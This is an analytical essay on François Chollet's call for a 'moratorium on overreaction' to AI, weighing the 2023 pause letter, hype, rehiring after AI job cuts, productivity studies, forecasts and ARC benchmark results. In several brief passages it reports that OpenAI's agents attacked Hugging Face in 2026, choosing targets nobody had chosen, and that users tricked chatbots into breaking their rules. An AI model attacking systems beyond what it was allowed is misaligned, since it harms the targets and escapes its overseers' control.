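People act on their beliefs about AI, but also for other reasons, so calmer beliefs would not change some decisions much. An investor who thinks the boom is a bubble may still buy shares, hoping to sell them to someone more enthusiastic. A company may adopt a chatbot mainly because its competitors have one.

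The circular process Chollet described makes it plausible that beliefs go further than the evidence. Suppose a manager gives even odds that AI will transform her industry within three years. She then hears about a successful demonstration, and success was three times as likely if AI will transform the industry as if it won't. She should now put the probability at 75%. But if she hears about the demonstration from five people and treats each report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and arrives at 99.6%. In the same way, five reports of a single failure that is equally strong evidence against transformation could take her from 50% to 0.4%, when 25% would have been right.

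But people can fear language models without overestimating them, so showing that a model isn't AGI doesn't show that worry about it is an overreaction. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed the letter but wrote within hours that a six-month pause was not the best idea. He added that large models can be very dangerous without being AGI or sentient, according to ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*.

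There is good support for the claim that overreaction causes harm that a pause would not prevent. A researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied language models for years, refused to sign the letter because it contained too little about concrete dangers. Murray reports that he thought the real danger was that models seem just intelligent enough for companies to use them in critical applications, but are less reliable than they look. This worry, like Marcus's, concerns deployment, which the letter would not have paused. In May 2024, Chollet gave an example from science, arguing that using language models to write a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow research down.

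The largest harm he alleged was to AI research. In June 2024 he suggested that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by making the field more secretive and committing it too heavily to language models, according to New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024). The figure is a guess about how the field would have developed otherwise. Whether such a delay counts as harm depends on whether one wants AGI soon. Most supporters of a pause, who asked for six months, would welcome it. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the pause letter, reasoned this way in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, she declined to sign partly because she thought work on language models distracted people from building AGI.

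A pause in AI development would prevent some overreaction, because each new model sets off another round of excitement. People can also do harm by reacting too little. OpenAI evidently did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and a moratorium on overreaction would not have made the company more careful.

Waiting to react improves a decision only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. Under Chollet's proposal, researchers could have kept testing models and learned a good deal about GPT-4 in six months, but companies would also have kept releasing new models. Aaronson's friend, whose papers on ChatGPT were out of date as soon as GPT-4 appeared, would have had the same problem. People might have reached a sober view of one model just as they began overreacting to the next. Chollet's moratorium would therefore work better if developers also slowed down, which he did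 not ask for.

### How can anyone recognise an overreaction?

It is hard to call a reaction excessive without knowing what the right one would be. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's own benchmark, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In mid-2024, a prediction that models would soon solve most of its puzzles would have seemed like an overreaction. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

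Chollet responded as his moratorium would require. Willison quotes him calling the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and telling people to update their intuitions about what AI can do. He also wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. The difficulty remains, even though he changed his mind promptly, because the claim that seemed excessive in June was correct by December.

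Some overreactions are recognisable even before anyone knows the right answer. Someone who would have said the same thing whatever a model did is not responding to evidence. Another sign is that a person's opinion swings too much. Suppose someone estimates the probability of an event and revises the estimate until the answer is known. If the estimates are well founded, nobody can predict whether the next revision will be up or down, and the squares of all the revisions add up, on average, to

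p(1 − p),

where p is the first estimate. For a first estimate of 50%, the average total is 0.25.

A commentator might start at 50%, go up to 80% after an impressive launch, drop to 30% after an embarrassing failure, return to 80%, and then see the event happen. The total is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.63. A total that high could be bad luck on one question, but if the average over dozens of such questions is that high, the commentator is overreacting to news.

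This test would detect swings towards excitement and towards dismissal equally well. It would also detect steady overconfidence, since someone who stays at 90% until the event fails to happen scores 0.81, compared with an expected total of 0.09. But it requires many questions whose answers become known, so it can assess forecasts about next year's benchmark scores or sales but not a belief that superintelligence will kill everyone.

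### Who could take part?

Chollet's moratorium would look different for different people. These examples are invented.

| Who | Overreaction to a success | Overreaction to a failure | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer | Dismisses a team after watching a demonstration | Bans a tool that handles routine letters well | Tries the tool on the company's own work |
| A newspaper | Announces human-level AI after one clever answer | Declares the technology worthless after one silly answer | Asks many questions before publishing |
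| An investor | Pays for growth that nobody has measured | Sells every AI share after one poor launch | Asks for revenue and customer numbers |
| A government | Replaces benefits officers with a chatbot | Cancels model testing because models seem stupid | Starts with measures it can easily reverse |

Unlike a developer that pauses training, the employer and the newspaper can mostly hold back from overreacting without their rivals doing the same, although the newspaper may lose some readers to more exciting papers.

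Investors and developers move the most money when they overreact, but they also have the least reason to stop. A fund that waits for revenue figures may miss the best investments, and a developer that describes its model modestly may lose money to a less modest one. Bengio saw the same problem with caution in general, and wrote that less careful companies had gained a competitive advantage since ChatGPT.

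Governments could help a little by punishing companies for false advertising. They could not forbid exaggeration in general without policing what people say, which would be much worse than the hype.

### Would staying calm delay action?

A call for calm could become an excuse to do nothing. Critics of the letter had asked how long it would take to work out safety rules, and Mowshowitz replied that slow action is no reason to wait until the danger is clearer. Bengio also defended acting when no expert could be certain about the danger.

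But people can hold modest beliefs and still act promptly. Suppose a new model might cause $10 billion of damage. A $100 million testing programme would halve the risk, and a $2 billion halt would remove it. An official who puts the probability of damage at 5% expects the tests to prevent $250 million of damage and the halt to prevent $500 million, so only the tests are worth their cost. A frightened official who puts the probability at 50% prefers the halt, because he expects it to prevent $5 billion of damage and the tests to prevent only $2.5 billion.

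In this example, the calm official still acts but chooses the cheaper measure. Exaggerated beliefs do little harm when a precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking anyway, but they matter when it is expensive, and many supporters of a pause want very expensive precautions. If the right probability is 50%, however, the calm official makes a serious mistake.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the spring of 2023 to the first weeks of Covid, when the public had not yet made up its mind, and expected opinions on AI to harden along political lines by the end of the year. If first impressions last, campaigners have good reason to speak early, but early exaggerations would also last.

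Whether avoiding overreaction matters as much as pausing research depends on how dangerous the research is. If AGI is a pipe dream, as Chollet wrote in January 2023, then bad decisions about existing systems are most of the problem, and halting training would do little about them. If the next few models could escape human control, that would be far worse than any amount of wasted investment. His suggestion therefore can't settle the argument about a pause, because whether people find it convincing depends largely on what they already believe about the danger.

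### Did the open letter spread hype?

Some of the letter's harshest critics accused it of causing the overreaction that Chollet complained about. Its first sentence warns that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The evidence it cites includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Two of that paper's four authors were the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google after criticising such models.

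Gebru objected that the letter cited the paper to support nearly the opposite of its argument. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she wrote that one of the paper's main points was that claiming language models have human-competitive intelligence is among the biggest harms they cause. Bender added that the letter supported its claims about current systems with OpenAI's publicity for GPT-4. Her complaint closely resembles Chollet's account of how hype spreads, in which a company praises its product, worried experts repeat the praise as a warning, and the product then seems even more powerful.

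On 31 March 2023 Gebru and her co-authors on the paper published a joint response through DAIR, her research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They wrote that the real harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems, and wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

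Gebru and Bender are right about the citation, because a paper on the harms of language models is poor evidence about systems with human-competitive intelligence. The broader charge of spreading hype is harder to prove. Investors probably pay more attention to sales pitches and to what their rivals are buying than to open letters. A warning can also be true even if it helps a company's sales.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could do so only because they were capable, which undermines Bender's claim that the risks had never been about AI that was too powerful. Her insistence that people remain responsible is stronger, since OpenAI chose to run those agents. In 2023 she also wrote that developers could control ChatGPT by simply not offering it as an easily accessible source of information. Mowshowitz replied that this amounts to not turning the system on. He also took such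 reactions as a sign that including present harms in the letter had won its drafters few allies among the people most concerned about those harms.

Chollet agrees with Bender and Gebru that exaggerated claims about AI are themselves harmful, and all three worry about the power of a few companies. But he thinks language models are tremendously useful for the right tasks, while Bender described ChatGPT as a source of "non-information" that poisons what people read. Chollet wants AGI research to succeed and complains that hype has delayed it, but Bender dismisses AGI as a fantasy. She had also been warning since 2020 against the rush to build ever larger language models, so she was more sympathetic than Chollet to slowing it down.

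With his moratorium, Chollet is mainly asking the audience to stop believing things without evidence, while Bender and Gebru want governments to regulate the companies that make the claims and sell the systems. A company that profits from exaggeration has little reason to heed a request for calm, so regulation is more likely to work on it.

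## Is overreaction to AI real, and does it do harm?

Chollet's moratorium makes sense only if people often believe more about AI than the evidence supports and do damage by acting on those beliefs. Researchers have been able to test this much better since 2025 than they could in 2023. Employers have tended to expect too much from AI in their own workplaces, though new models have tended to perform better than forecasters predicted.

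### Jobs cut too soon

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used a chatbot to cut customer service costs, then started recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Such reversals are now nicknamed the "AI boomerang".

Ford is the other common example, but it fits less well. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control performed worse than it expected. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that some of them came from suppliers, and that Ford has not said it dismissed them all because of AI. Ford trusted its tools too much, but that doesn't mean it dismissed 350 engineers and then rehired them.

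Nobody knows how common these reversals are. Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later hired for that exact role. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning, also arrived at 32%, but as a share of the organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. The two figures are hard to reconcile because together they imply that practically every organisation had cut jobs over AI. Robert Half counted organisations that had cut even a single role, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

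A third survey, by the employment-testing company SHL, is even harder to believe. According to People Matters, nearly one in five of more than 1,000 US workers said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. That share of the American workforce would be more than 30 million people, but KSL puts the number affected by AI job cuts in the tens of thousands. All three survey companies also sell services to employers worried about staffing. However, SHL's Lucy Beaumont says companies don't always publicise their reversals, so news reports probably miss some.

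Better evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey, conducted with central banks, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said that AI had not changed employment at their firms over the past three years. So premature job cuts, though real, are probably not typical.

In Robert Half's survey, 40% of managers whose organisations had rehired staff cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, 38% a greater need for human oversight than they had expected, and 35% disappointing productivity gains. Some of these employers had misjudged the jobs more than they misjudged AI, because they didn't know what their staff's work involved, and calmer beliefs about AI would not have given them that knowledge.

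### Expected and measured gains

In early 2025 the evaluation group METR compared what programmers expected from AI with what they got. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

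For a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers expected to need 46 minutes on average with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed 48, but they had actually needed about 71, so AI had made them 19% slower. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting that AI would shorten the work by 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers were still wrong after hours of direct experience, which supports Chollet's complaint about how people form beliefs, but also means that waiting a few months might not correct those beliefs.

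The sample was tiny, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same work.

Later models probably did speed developers up. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Work with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first study and 4% less for the 47 new ones, although both uncertainty ranges include zero effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A sceptic who still cites the first study's 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools is therefore overreacting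 to a failure.

People still estimate far larger gains from AI than either experiment supports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between the perceived and measured effects of AI.

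Whole companies have so far gained little productivity from AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over three years. The average gain was 0.29%. The same executives expect 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times as much. These averages are rough because Yotzov and colleagues counted every effect above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that doubled its output per worker would count as a 7.5% gain. The forecast can't be checked until about the end of 2028. Most of the executives (60%) expect no effect at all, so high expectations are not widespread.

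Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives. When asked directly, the executives said on average that AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about AI's effect on revenue and employment implied smaller gains, about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in the remaining sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later. METR's first experiment suggests that the executives may instead feel more productive than they are. If Baslandze and colleagues are right, revenue should catch up within a few years.

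It is also hard to say what a proportionate expectation would be. Yotzov and colleagues cite one economist's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another estimate that generative AI alone could raise it by 1.5 percentage points every year. Over ten years, the second estimate is more than twenty times the first, and only a little of that difference comes from their using different measures of productivity.

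Many firms have done what Chollet asked. More than 40% of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey had not invested in AI in 2025, most commonly because they considered the technology too immature.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, on the future of AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model of 2026 would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems, and that models would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

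Making five years of expected progress in a few weeks was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and 14% would have meant about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. Still, an earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

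The next test used a different measure, the longest programming task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had risen in under three weeks by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

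Machine learning experts expected far too much from AI tools in METR's experiment, while the institute's experts expected too little of AI on benchmarks. These findings are compatible, because people can easily underrate how fast models improve while overrating how much they help with everyday work. A benchmark problem is self-contained, and a model either solves it or doesn't, whereas a programmer using AI has to explain the task, check the result and make it fit a million lines of older code.

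Overestimating AI does a different kind of harm from underestimating it. An employer that cuts staff because it expected too much of AI can rehire them, although nearly half of the US workers in SHL's survey would want a significant pay rise before going back. If AI is as dangerous as supporters of a pause believe, a government that underestimates it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### How Chollet's own expectations fared

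In January 2023, Chollet complained that everyone seemed certain AI would change civilisation within two or three years. Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey almost exactly three years later, when nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity, so Chollet was right to doubt the prediction.

His pessimistic case, in which language models would sell only to niches such as copywriting, failed just as clearly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 41% of firms used language models to write text. Use is still shallow, since the executives surveyed averaged only 1.5 hours a week with AI. This revenue also doesn't rule out a bubble, because investors may have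 paid too much for it. But Chollet had expected an outcome between his two cases, and the industry is now much closer to the optimistic one.

Chollet's view that language models only memorise and fill in gaps is harder to assess. After OpenAI's o3 solved most of the first set of ARC puzzles, he suggested that it worked differently, and guessed that it uses a language model to guide a search through many possible chains of reasoning, and so assembles a new method for each puzzle. Willison wondered whether such a system still counts as a language model.

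This defence may be technically correct, but it supports only a narrow version of the claim. Employers and legislators want to know what AI companies' products can do, and have no reason to care whether engineers call them language models.

In January 2025 Chollet argued that people misunderstood what passing ARC-AGI-1 meant. It was the simplest test of adaptability he could design, so failing it was damning, but passing it showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence". He had also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95%. The cheaper version of o3 later scored only 4% in partial testing, so he had judged that model's limits well.

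Those limits did not last. Running o3 on the first set had cost about $17 a puzzle even in its economical mode. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents a puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. In March the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation's reports give these best scores:

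| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with the foundation's standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with memory features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The 62.7% figure is the fair comparison with the earlier scores. Even by that figure, a test built to expose what frontier models lacked became much less effective at doing so within six months. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

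Chollet has meanwhile shortened his own forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. In early 2023 he had called AGI in five years a pipe dream. He expects it to come from combining language models with program synthesis, in which a system writes small programs to solve new problems, and he thinks researchers could manage that soon. He still doesn't think bigger language models will lead to AGI. But people who hear "AGI in five years" may reasonably start preparing, whichever method he has in mind.

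### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of the 2023 letter feared that dramatic warnings would distract from existing harms. An editorial in the journal Nature made the same complaint that year, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was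 of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

As one would expect, the items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points, and in all groups people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

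One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, but that experiment included no Britons, so nobody has repeated the British half of the second.

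The finding is more credible because Hoes does not seem to have wanted to help the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that she announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom". But five headlines and an immediate questionnaire can't show the effects of years of coverage. The critics were also worried about legislators and funders, whose time and money are more limited than a survey participant's capacity for concern.

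There is only scattered evidence about those people, and most of it is reassuring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous largest grant to the group. But at the British summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophes. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies could deal better with the other harms. That was defensible, but critics of the letter could fairly say that extinction got more attention from prime ministers than the other harms did.

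Warnings of extinction may not move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Crying wolf

Aschenbrenner worried in 2023 that people who heard an alarm too early would ignore a later one. Others who took the danger seriously described how this might happen. If AI capable of killing everyone were more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, but nothing like the catastrophe that famous scientists had warned about. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look foolish. The people who needed to act would remember the false alarm when the real danger approached.

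If AI keeps doing more impressive things and still seems harmless, the warnings of 2023 could look sillier, because people would be enjoying the technology every day. This counters the reply that AI's continued progress will stop people from looking back on 2023 as a fuss about nothing.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how much credibility people lose by raising it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years and an 80% chance that it arrives later. A loud warning now raises the chance that governments are ready for an early arrival from 10% to 40%, which adds six percentage points to the overall chance of being ready. The warning does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of being ready for a late arrival by more than 7.5 points.

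So far there is little sign of such a loss, and the public and experts do not seem to have learned to tune out warnings. More than three years after the letter, most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and Amodei, who ignored the letter, now wants to slow down. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040.

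There is some evidence on the other side. Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and the companies ignored the first call for a pause. But no one has reported that Trump bases his view on the failure of earlier predictions, and the companies ignored the call when it was new. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak public response to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, neither of which involves lost credibility.

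This is a weak test of the argument, though. The fear was about what would happen if a decade passed without incident, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Without events like that, the same warnings might already look dated. The letter also gave no date for a catastrophe, so it is hard to discredit or confirm.

### What was reasonable to believe in early 2023?

Some claims people made in early 2023 turned out to be true although nobody had good grounds for them, and some sensible forecasts from that time failed.

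| Belief in early 2023 | Support at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change civilisation within two or three years | Demonstrations and repetition | By January 2026 most firms had seen no effect on productivity |
| Language models may sell only to niches | Early products did sell mainly there | Wrong within about two years |
| AGI is a pipe dream | Models failed simple puzzles that people solve easily | Undecided, but Chollet now expects it in about five years |
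| Companies will trust unreliable systems too much | Several cases, including CNET's faulty articles | Confirmed at Klarna and Ford, among others |
| Developers cannot reliably control their most capable systems | Chatbots that users could trick into breaking their rules | Confirmed in 2026, when agents attacked targets nobody had chosen |
| The next generation of models could be catastrophic | Arguments, with almost no observations | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 without a catastrophe |

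The clearest overreactions were predictions with short deadlines. Investors who expected a new civilisation by 2026 had little evidence for it, and so did anyone who expected the model after GPT-4 to end the world. Supporting the letter required neither belief. Its supporters claimed that developers could not reliably control what they were building, and the evidence for this was modest in 2023 but is much stronger now. Chollet's suggestion gave people no way to distinguish that claim from the hype around it, and six months of calm would have been too short to find out whether it was true, because the best evidence for it took more than three years to appear.
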